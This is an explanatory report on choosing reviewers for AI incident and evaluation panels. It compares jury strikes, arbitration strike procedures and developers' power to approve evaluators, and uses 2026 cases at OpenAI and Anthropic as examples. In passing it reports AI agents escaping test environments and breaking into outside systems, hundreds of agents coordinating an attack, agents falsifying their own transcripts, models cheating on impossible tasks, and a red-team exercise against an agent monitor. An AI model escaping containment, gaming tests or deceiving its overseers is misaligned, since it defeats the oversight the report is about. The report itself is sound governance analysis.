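# Selecting the members of AI incident review panels: strikes, random draws and rotation

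## What a review panel does and how strikes can be misused

A review panel is a small group of people who establish what happened in one incident involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or who settle one disputed result from a test of such a system. Courts, arbitration bodies and trade tribunals have long had to choose who decides a case, and they use a few methods: the interested sides remove names from a list, an official draws lots, the next person in a fixed order takes the case, or an outside authority appoints someone. Each method leaves an interested side some room to influence the finding by influencing who is chosen.

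A review panel is meant for events like the one in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating software) escaped an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

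### Causes of an incident, and results in dispute

An incident panel works backwards from an event to its causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes the steps. Investigators collect the logs, fill in any gaps, and reconstruct what the agent received and did at each stage. They then look for root causes well beyond the immediate technical failure, which can include the institution's choices about how to deploy the system. The paper models this on aviation, where investigators almost always trace the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a crash. An incident panel may therefore criticise management decisions as well as software.

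The definition of an incident is open to argument, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those in use. The EU AI Act counts only harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires actual harm, but one of its four categories covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Here, "incident" covers both harm events and near misses, as it does in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

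The definition of an incident matters for panel selection because a developer that can show no incident took place has no need to strike anyone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

An evaluation panel decides a narrower question, which is whether a disputed evaluation result should stand. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a developer's release may depend on the result. The same score can often be interpreted in more than one way. Arnold and Llerena recount that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An evaluator might treat such runs as evidence of a dangerous capability, while the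 developer argues that they show only that the test was badly built.

Reviewers of a test can often ask for it to be run again, but an incident panel can't do this and depends on records, most of which the developer holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the most important ones: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent could use.

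### Who has a stake

A party is anyone who has a stake in the panel's finding and a say in who sits on it. The developer usually has the most to lose. Several of the questions Arnold and Llerena list for an investigator of the Hugging Face breach concern the developer's competence: whether it had secured the test environment adequately, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to notice the breach, and how quickly it told those affected. A bad answer to any of these could lose a developer customers, invite a lawsuit or delay the next model. OpenAI's technical report, which OpenAI says it checked with outside advisers, contains at least one bad answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. A developer can also gain from a panel. If independent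 reviewers conclude that nobody could easily have foreseen a failure, the company can resume testing with better support than its own word.

The harmed organisation wants the panel to find that the developer caused the incident, because that supports a claim for compensation and reassures the organisation's users. But a panel that traces the causes far enough may find weaknesses in the organisation's own defences. An evaluator, the body that designed or ran a test, mainly risks its reputation, because if a panel overturns one of its results, people will doubt the others. An evaluator that relies on developers for access to their models also has a reason to fear a very public win against one of them. A regulator gains grounds to act, and perhaps an argument for wider powers, though the panel may find that the regulator's own rules failed to prevent the danger.

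How much this matters depends on what follows from a finding. Wei and Heim distinguish incident systems that aim at learning from those that aim at accountability, and observe that few systems have both aims because the two call for opposite designs. People report candidly when they do not expect a fine. Proposals for permanent AI investigation bodies in the United States mostly lean towards learning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls for an independent board that would look for root causes and make safety recommendations. A bill in the House of Representatives, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board with no enforcement powers, whose reviews would assign no civil or criminal liability; it would also set rules on membership and conflicts of interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review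 Major Cyber Incidents*. Such limits make a bad finding less damaging to the developer, but a public account of ignored warnings still does harm without a fine.

The parties do not always form two opposed camps, though most of the theory assumes that they do. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) analyses two sides that want opposite things and both know how every candidate leans. This fits a trial fairly well, and probably a dispute between one developer and one evaluator, but an incident with four parties may be quite different. The developer and the harmed organisation could both prefer reviewers who are lenient about lax security, while only the regulator wants strict ones.

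### From pool to panel

Panel members are selected from a pool, a list of eligible people that some institutions call a roster. Jury selection in the US federal courts, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, follows the usual order. The court compiles a master list and summons a random group from it. Either side may then ask the judge to exclude particular people for cause. Each side may also remove a fixed number of people without giving a reason. Others summoned for the same day replace those removed, and the people who remain at the end form the jury.

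A review panel could follow the same sequence with a much shorter list. Somebody keeps a pool of, say, thirty specialists. When a case arises, a neutral official removes anyone with a conflict of interest. The parties then strike names, or the official draws lots, until three or five people remain.

A challenge for cause is a request to remove a candidate for a stated reason, and somebody neutral decides whether to grant it. Nolo's *challenge term*, a legal definition for lay readers, gives the example of a juror who used to work for the defendant. If the judge finds the reason weak, the juror stays. With a strike, which jury law calls a peremptory challenge, a party removes a candidate without giving a reason, and nobody neutral reviews the choice. UNC School of Government's *Jury Selection*, a guide to North Carolina practice, explains that counsel must state grounds for a challenge for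 cause but not for a peremptory one.

Courts limit the number of strikes because nobody checks a strike in advance. Many parties in jury trials don't use all of theirs. In North Carolina felony cases from 2010 to 2012, prosecutors used all or all but one of their strikes in 17.4% of cases and defendants in 41.0%, according to figures in *Down to the Last Strike* (2025). But parties who must cut a list of seven names down to three have to use every strike.

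US courts put one limit on the freedom to strike. Under the Supreme Court's *Batson* rule, a party who suspects that the other side is striking jurors for a discriminatory reason can object. The striking side must then explain the strike, and the objector may argue that the explanation is a pretext. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021) notes that a court can nullify a strike based merely on a juror's race. The rule does not cover strikes based on expertise, so a developer could strike every candidate who knew how to contain an AI agent without breaking it.

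The best argument for allowing strikes is that the parties often know things about the candidates that the appointing official does not, and a strike lets them use that knowledge without having to prove it. A party may have good grounds to distrust a candidate but no evidence that would persuade a judge. It may also accept a finding against it more readily if it had the chance to remove the people it trusted least.

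Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what AI companies and governments understand about this technology, so many of the people best able to read an agent's logs will have worked for a developer. If every past job at an AI company is treated as cause for removal, the pool may shrink to people who cannot do the work. But if no such job counts as cause, the parties will use their strikes on conflicts that the neutral official should have handled.

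### Three forms of strategic striking

In this report, "strategic striking" means using the selection procedure to get a favourable panel, a weak panel or no panel. It takes three forms, and the labels for them are this report's own, not legal terms.

A partisan strike removes a fit candidate because the striking party expects that person to find against it. In a study by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson that Cohen and colleagues cite, prosecutors disproportionately struck younger jurors and defence lawyers older ones, which left fewer jurors at both ends of the age range. Cohen and colleagues also cite work by Diamond and co-authors, which suggests that opposing strikes may partly cancel out on average. This is the usual argument for giving both sides the same number of strikes. It is reasonable for a jury of lay people, but a technical panel might lose more expertise in reaching the same balance,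 if the candidates with the firmest views on AI safety also know the most about it.

A strike is tactical when a party removes someone other than its least preferred candidate because the selection rule rewards doing so. Suppose the harmed organisation also dislikes the developer's least preferred candidate. The developer can leave that candidate for the organisation to strike and use its own strike on someone it objects to less.

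Blocking means using strikes, refusals or silence to delay a panel or prevent its formation. In a hypothetical case, the rules say that no panel can sit until both parties have returned their strikes. The developer asks for another week, disputes whether two of the candidates belong on the list, and then stops answering letters. After two months there is still no panel, even though the developer has not removed any candidates.

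Partisan strikes are the hardest of these to police. Strikes are meant to let a party remove a candidate whose bias it suspects but cannot prove. When no reason is recorded, outsiders cannot distinguish this from striking a fair-minded candidate for being rigorous. It therefore makes more sense to judge a selection method by the opportunities for misuse it leaves than to rely on catching the people who misuse it.

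### How to compare the methods

Five tests apply to every method below. One is resistance to strategic striking, measured by how much a party gains from gaming the procedure instead of removing the candidates it trusts least. Each form of strategic striking is assessed separately, because a rule that stops blocking may do nothing to prevent partisan strikes.

A selection method should also protect the pool from capture, which is when an interested party gets a panel, or a pool, that leans its way. A party that has shaped the pool may not need its strikes at all, and even an honest lottery will reproduce any slant already in the pool. Evidence from juries shows how much the pool matters, though any slant there need not be deliberate. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that geographic disparities among seated jurors closely track those in the jury pools, and another, by Flanagan, that the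 make-up of the randomly drawn pool affects the probability of conviction.

Evidence from juries is least useful for judging whether a selection method produces competent panels. US law calls for jurors to be drawn from a fair cross section of the community, so Cohen and colleagues judge a selection method by how closely the people selected mirror the whole population. A review panel, however, has to get a technical question right, so it needs someone who can reconstruct what an agent did from its logs. For incidents, it probably also needs someone who understands how organisations fail, because three excellent engineers could miss an important management decision.

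The deadlines in reporting laws are an obvious benchmark for how quickly a panel should form, although they bind the developer and not the panel. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows between two and fifteen days for notification, depending on the harm, and SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A panel that takes two months to form will have to work with whatever records the developer has kept, which is one reason to support GovAI's proposal that the law specify what data developers must preserve. There is also a case for allowing more time. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have a more relaxed reporting timetable so that the company can deal with the damage first. A disputed evaluation may be more urgent than an incident if a release is on hold until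 the dispute is resolved.

The last test is whether the parties accept the panel, meaning that they will cooperate with it and treat its finding as settling the matter even when they lose. This test conflicts with the others, because the surest way to win a developer's consent is to let it remove the people it fears. Acceptance would matter less if panels had the legal power to demand evidence. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation of incidents. Where no other law compels a developer to open its logs to outsiders, a panel that the developer rejects may have very little to examine.

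## How reviewers of AI incidents have been chosen so far

AI companies mostly choose their own outside reviewers. In October 2026 Reuters reported that experts were worried about this at both Anthropic and OpenAI, in a story NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reviewers also depend on the company for access and records, and often need its approval before they publish. A developer that can narrow the questions or withhold logs may see little need to keep a critic off the team, so the terms of each review matter as much as the choice of reviewers.

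### The Hugging Face review

The fullest public record comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the outside findings appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the work in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and joined under a contract with METR. The team reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on OpenAI's premises that evening.

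OpenAI could have rejected any of the three reviewers, whoever proposed them, because they worked in its building at its invitation. In an arbitration, Hugging Face, the organisation harmed, would have had as much say as OpenAI, but it had no such role in the agreement that the reviewers describe.

The review was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. The reviewers pointed out in a draft that this left gaps. OpenAI then ran a simple search for the message board that the agents had used to coordinate, and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which duplicated the first set. To test how complete the file was, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the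 transcript of the agent behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their file accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Outsiders can therefore check a file that the developer has put together, if they have enough time. But OpenAI decided how much time the team had. If it had disliked the early drafts, it could have refused the team more time, and the public would have received a report based on the smaller file.

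Other limits remained until the end of the review. The reviewers could not run the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data and received it several times. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

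The reviewers also had far too much to read in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that it lied to them. A judge would probably excuse for cause a human juror who had taken part in the events under review, but no other tool could have got through the material in time.

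OpenAI's influence over the questions probably mattered more than its influence over the choice of reviewers. Six of the agreement's seven questions resemble ones in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer also suited OpenAI. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be broken into in the way the instructions required, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

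The agreement excluded from the review how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Investigators following the aviation model would spend much of their time on these questions. Because the reviewers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's management, the company did not need to keep out anyone who might criticise it.

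OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest. In return, the reviewers could state on the first page whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted it.

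METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, use that the reviewers value at roughly $400,000. The reviewers were under stronger pressure, without OpenAI having to do anything, because they wanted developers to invite outsiders again. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from doing so after a serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

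Even so, the reviewers reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts. So reviewers invited by a developer can publish findings that hurt it. The bigger weakness is that they agreed not to look at some things.

METR wants more than this. It has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models involved and studying their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. One reader who commented on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The reader asked for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and for laws to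 compel it if companies would not volunteer.

### METR inside Anthropic

By October 2026 METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and got into outside organisations' systems.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for a METR team inside the company that give the reviewers much more than the July team had at OpenAI. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.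 Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told the agency that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other partners get less favourable terms. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

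The dispute over publication also arose earlier, in the testing of new models. When the outside evaluator METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Anthropic could review and edit the draft of METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The two arrangements differ greatly in how reviewers are chosen. A bank does not pick its examiners and cannot end the arrangement, whereas Anthropic invited METR and so chose the organisation to which it granted the freedom to publish.

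Anthropic has published criteria for choosing evaluators. As Clubic describes them, an evaluator needs deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to be well behaved. It must hold no shares in Anthropic and must not depend on it for money or operations. It also needs wide access and the freedom to publish. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and also decides who meets them.

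Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dispute METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In a court, Sacks' objection would be a challenge for cause. Here nobody can rule on it, so the doubt about whatever METR publishes remains unresolved, whether or not the objection has merit.

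Part of the problem is that developers keep turning to the same people. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. It also lists a three-week exercise in October 2026 in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. With the Hugging Face review and the team at Anthropic included, a handful of specialists account for a large share of the outside scrutiny at two of the leading companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. His concern is reasonable, but few other organisations have yet shown that they can do this work.

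### Accenture, a business partner as evaluator

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September and said that it would fund Accenture's work directly, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

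Anthropic and Accenture were already partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The companies also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design AI products for its clients. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading businesses to adopt the models it has agreed to test, and a public finding that those models are unsafe would make that harder.

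On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what independence should mean. They wrote that, at a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings and have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies. Accenture fails the last condition on any ordinary reading. Anthropic could reply that a firm of Accenture's size does not depend on any one AI supplier. That may be true of the firm as a whole, but the argument is less convincing for the people in the joint business group and for whoever has to choose between publishing a bad result and protecting a large account.

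METR, by contrast, funds its own work at Anthropic. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. Outside funding removes the incentive to please a paying client, but METR still needs an invitation from the company.

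Evaluators need an invitation only because the developer controls access to the model. METR lists its work on OpenAI and Anthropic models, from March 2023 to September 2026, as partnerships, but labels its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". Those Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, so METR could appoint itself. Access to the model is unlikely to be enough after an incident, because the download does not include the developer's logs.

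### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, and even critics of the scheme think they are good choices. The blogger thezvi, for example, calls them credible partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but objects to the terms of the agreements.

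The terms vary from one assessor to the next:

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
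| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms give its findings some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The protection is weaker for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

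Mother Jones reported that OpenAI also gets to approve each member of the research teams "in many cases". The magazine does not identify the assessors or quote a clause to that effect, and it discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The claim is plausible, since a company is unlikely to give people access to unreleased models without checking who they are, but it rests on one outlet's account. That account also leaves open whether the power works like a challenge for cause, with OpenAI able to reject a person only on security grounds, or like a strike, which needs no particular reason.

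OpenAI responded to other complaints in a statement to NPR, reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The company pointed out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally. The statement does not address the approval of team members.

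Control over interviews may matter as much as control over the team. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees can't use that route to report a problem quietly. OpenAI has also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated ground was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but employees will remember them when deciding how frank to be with an assessor.

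METR had also asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, with the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement covers less than METR had proposed. Apollo's assessment covers whether models tried to subvert controls during internal use, so it may still turn up incidents, but searching for problems in general is different from reconstructing one failure. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

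The assessors do have their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that conflict-of-interest policies help support its work. Such a policy can keep an unsuitable person off a team, but Apollo applies it to its own staff, so no neutral party decides the hard cases.

### Panels that governments appoint

Governments, rather than developers, have chosen the members of some expert panels. The EU AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), and under Article 68 the European Commission selects its members. The experts must have up-to-date technical knowledge and be independent of any AI provider, and each files a public declaration of interests. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, with limits on how many could come from one country. The panel held a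 special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model, and can request access to the model for the evaluation.

Someone still has to pick a few people from the pool of sixty to review each case. The independence rule also excludes specialists who work for developers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less relevant to incidents because it assesses research. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. A similar cap on affiliations would be a simple protection against the obvious danger for an incident pool, that one company's former staff fill most of the places.

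The United States, by contrast, included industry members on its Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major hacking incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 (2021) called for a board of federal officials and people from private security and software companies, and the Secretary of Homeland Security chose the companies. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google. When the board examined the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service, which competes with Google's, she recused herself and another member took her place. The board found that the breach had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. So a panel with industry members can reach a harsh finding about a large company, at least when members with an obvious conflict of interest do not take part.

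The board was vulnerable to the authority that appointed it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals stopped the board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American telephone companies.

### What pledges and bills leave open

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such agreements count towards the commitment, a developer can fulfil its promise with assessors it selects itself and a scope it agrees with them.

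Two California bills would control who is eligible without assigning anyone to a case. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private oversight bodies, from which developers could seek certification. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Both would probably keep out the least qualified candidates, but a developer could still choose the most lenient body or auditor available. Having someone else make the assignment, for instance by lot, would prevent this.

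GovAI's September brief calls for mandatory independent investigations of serious incidents. With a legal duty in place, a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody. The duty would not settle who picks the investigator, though, and a company that must accept an investigation has more reason to care who conducts it.

In the meantime, a court may do some of the reviewing. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI did not choose the judge, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out why an AI agent did something, and it encourages everyone involved to say as little as possible.

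### Approval works like an unlimited number of strikes

In these cases the developer has usually chosen the reviewing organisation and has had a large say in what the reviewers may examine. Funding varies, with METR covering its own costs and Anthropic funding Accenture. Freedom to publish also varies and has improved, as METR's terms at Anthropic show, but developers' power to choose their reviewers has changed much less.

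A developer whose approval is needed for each reviewer can keep refusing candidates, without giving a reason, until one suits it. Unlike a party in a jury trial, it has no limit on its strikes, and no opposing party can strike candidates to balance the result.

Refusals of this kind are also hard to see from outside, because a rejected reviewer doesn't leave a visible gap in the text as a redaction does, and METR and Apollo have both won the right to comment on redactions. Press coverage of OpenAI's assessors names nobody the company turned down. OpenAI may never have refused anyone, or the assessors may have put forward only people they expected it to accept. An organisation that hopes to be invited back next year has good reason to do that, and the footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that the prospect of future invitations already affects the way careful reviewers write.

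Developers have a legitimate interest in who enters their buildings, since a reviewer might be a security risk or might soon work for a competitor. Someone neutral could judge such objections one at a time, with the reasons on record. An open-ended right of approval also lets a developer reject a candidate just for being thorough. And a developer with that right never has to decide whom it objects to most, as it would if it had a limited number of strikes.

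## Striking names from a shared list

Arbitration agencies supply private judges for disputes such as those between unions and employers. They commonly send both parties the same list of candidates and give each party a limited number of strikes, which the parties use to cut the list down to one name. *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, a 2014 economics article by de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, compares ways of doing this, and one of its examples shows how much depends on the procedure.

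Five candidates, a, b, c, d and e, are on the list for a single seat. Party 1 ranks them in that order, and party 2 ranks them b, a, c, d, e. Each party knows the other's ranking. The parties might be a developer and an evaluator who disagree only about which of the top two candidates should have the seat.

### Alternating strikes

With alternating strikes, the parties take turns removing one name until one is left. Five names need four turns, and party 1 takes the first and third. Suppose both parties play sincerely, meaning each always removes the remaining candidate it likes least. Party 1 removes e, party 2 removes d and party 1 removes c. Party 2 then removes a, leaving b, its favourite.

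Party 1 can prevent this by striking b first. That leaves a, c, d and e, and both parties like a best of these. Party 2 could still strike a out of spite, but if it cares only about who gets the seat, it will strike one of the others. Party 1 will do the same on its next turn, and the seat will go to a. Party 1 could make this tactical strike because party 2 also dislikes c, d and e and would help to remove them.

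A party can find its best strike by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. Party 2 makes the last strike, from two names, and will never leave e. Party 1 knows from the start that e can't be selected, so it doesn't need to strike e. Party 1 makes the second-to-last strike, from three names, and can use it to keep out d.

Carrying this reasoning back to the first turn gives a shortcut. It reverses the order of the strikes, so that 1, 2, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1, and has each party remove its least preferred remaining candidate. Party 2 removes e, party 1 removes d, party 2 removes c and party 1 removes b, which leaves a. The shortcut finds the winner but not the order of the real strikes, since party 1 has to strike b on its first turn. If party 2 starts instead, the same method leaves b, so in this example the party that strikes first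 gets its favourite.

Another method finds both answers at once. In each round, each party removes its least preferred remaining name, and they stop when another round would leave nobody. In the example, this leaves a and b. The 2012 version of *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, by de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, credits this result to the economist Nejat Anbarci.

Tactical striking gains nothing when the parties rank the candidates in opposite orders. Suppose party 2's ranking is e, d, c, b, a, the reverse of party 1's. If both play sincerely, party 1 removes e, party 2 removes a, party 1 removes d and party 2 removes b. That leaves c, the median candidate on both lists. If both play tactically, backward induction also leads to c, whichever party starts. Neither party can leave an unwanted name for the other to strike, because each party's worst candidates are the other's best.

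So tactical strikes help a party only when both parties dislike some of the same candidates, as they may when both think a candidate incompetent. The procedure is also slow. A list of nine names takes eight turns, and a party that wants to block the panel can ask for more time at each of its turns.

### Strike-and-rank

Many arbitration agencies use strike-and-rank, a single-step procedure that de Clippel and colleagues call veto-rank. Each party receives the full list and, without seeing the other's reply, strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. A strike by either party removes a candidate. With five names, each party strikes two and ranks three, so at least one candidate always remains. The remaining candidate with the lowest sum of ranks is selected, and a lottery breaks any tie.

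If both parties are sincere, both strike d and e. Party 1 ranks a first and party 2 ranks it second, so its ranks add up to three. The ranks for b also add up to three, and those for c add up to six. A lottery then decides between a and b.

Party 1 can turn this even chance into a certainty by striking b instead of d. It gives up nothing, because party 2 will strike d anyway. That leaves a and c, and a wins by three points to five. But party 2 can reason in the same way and strike a. If both do this, they remove each other's favourites and the seat goes to c, whom both like less than a or b.

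| Who plays tactically | Party 1 strikes | Party 2 strikes | Names left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | d, e | d, e | a, b, c | a or b, by lot |
| Party 1 only | b, e | d, e | a, c | a |
| Party 2 only | d, e | a, e | b, c | b |
| Both | b, e | a, e | c, d | c |

Each party wants to be the only one to play tactically. If party 1 knew that party 2 would strike a, it would do best to strike sincerely and settle for b, but the replies are secret, so it has to guess. The result of a wrong guess can be even worse than the table suggests. Party 1 could also secure a against a sincere opponent by striking b and c, and party 2 could secure b against a sincere opponent by striking a and d. If both do this, the only name left is e, the last choice of both.

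The result can be bad even when neither party guesses wrong. De Clippel and colleagues give a case in which party 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Both rank b second. Party 1 strikes e and b, hoping for a, while party 2 strikes a and b, hoping for e, and c gets the seat. Neither party can get a better result by changing only its own strikes, because the other's strike against b would still stand. Economists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium.

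### Why no simultaneous procedure is safe

De Clippel and colleagues judge each procedure by two standards. A result is Pareto efficient if no other candidate on the list would suit both parties better. In the five-candidate example, a and b are efficient, while c, d and e are not, because both parties prefer a to each of them. A result passes the minimal satisfaction test if each party prefers it to at least (n − 1)/2 of the other candidates, where n is the number of names on the list. With five names, both parties must rank the winner third or better, so a, b and c pass.

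A result can meet one standard but fail the other. For example, always choosing party 1's favourite would be efficient, but that person might be party 2's last choice.

When both parties strike and rank sincerely, the method always meets both standards. The strikes remove everyone in the bottom part of either list. If both parties preferred some other candidate to the winner, that candidate would also have survived the strikes and would have won with a lower sum of ranks. This is probably why agencies like the method. But the parties have reasons not to be sincere, and de Clippel and colleagues argue that the same weakness affects every simultaneous procedure, meaning any in which neither party sees the other's choice before making its own.

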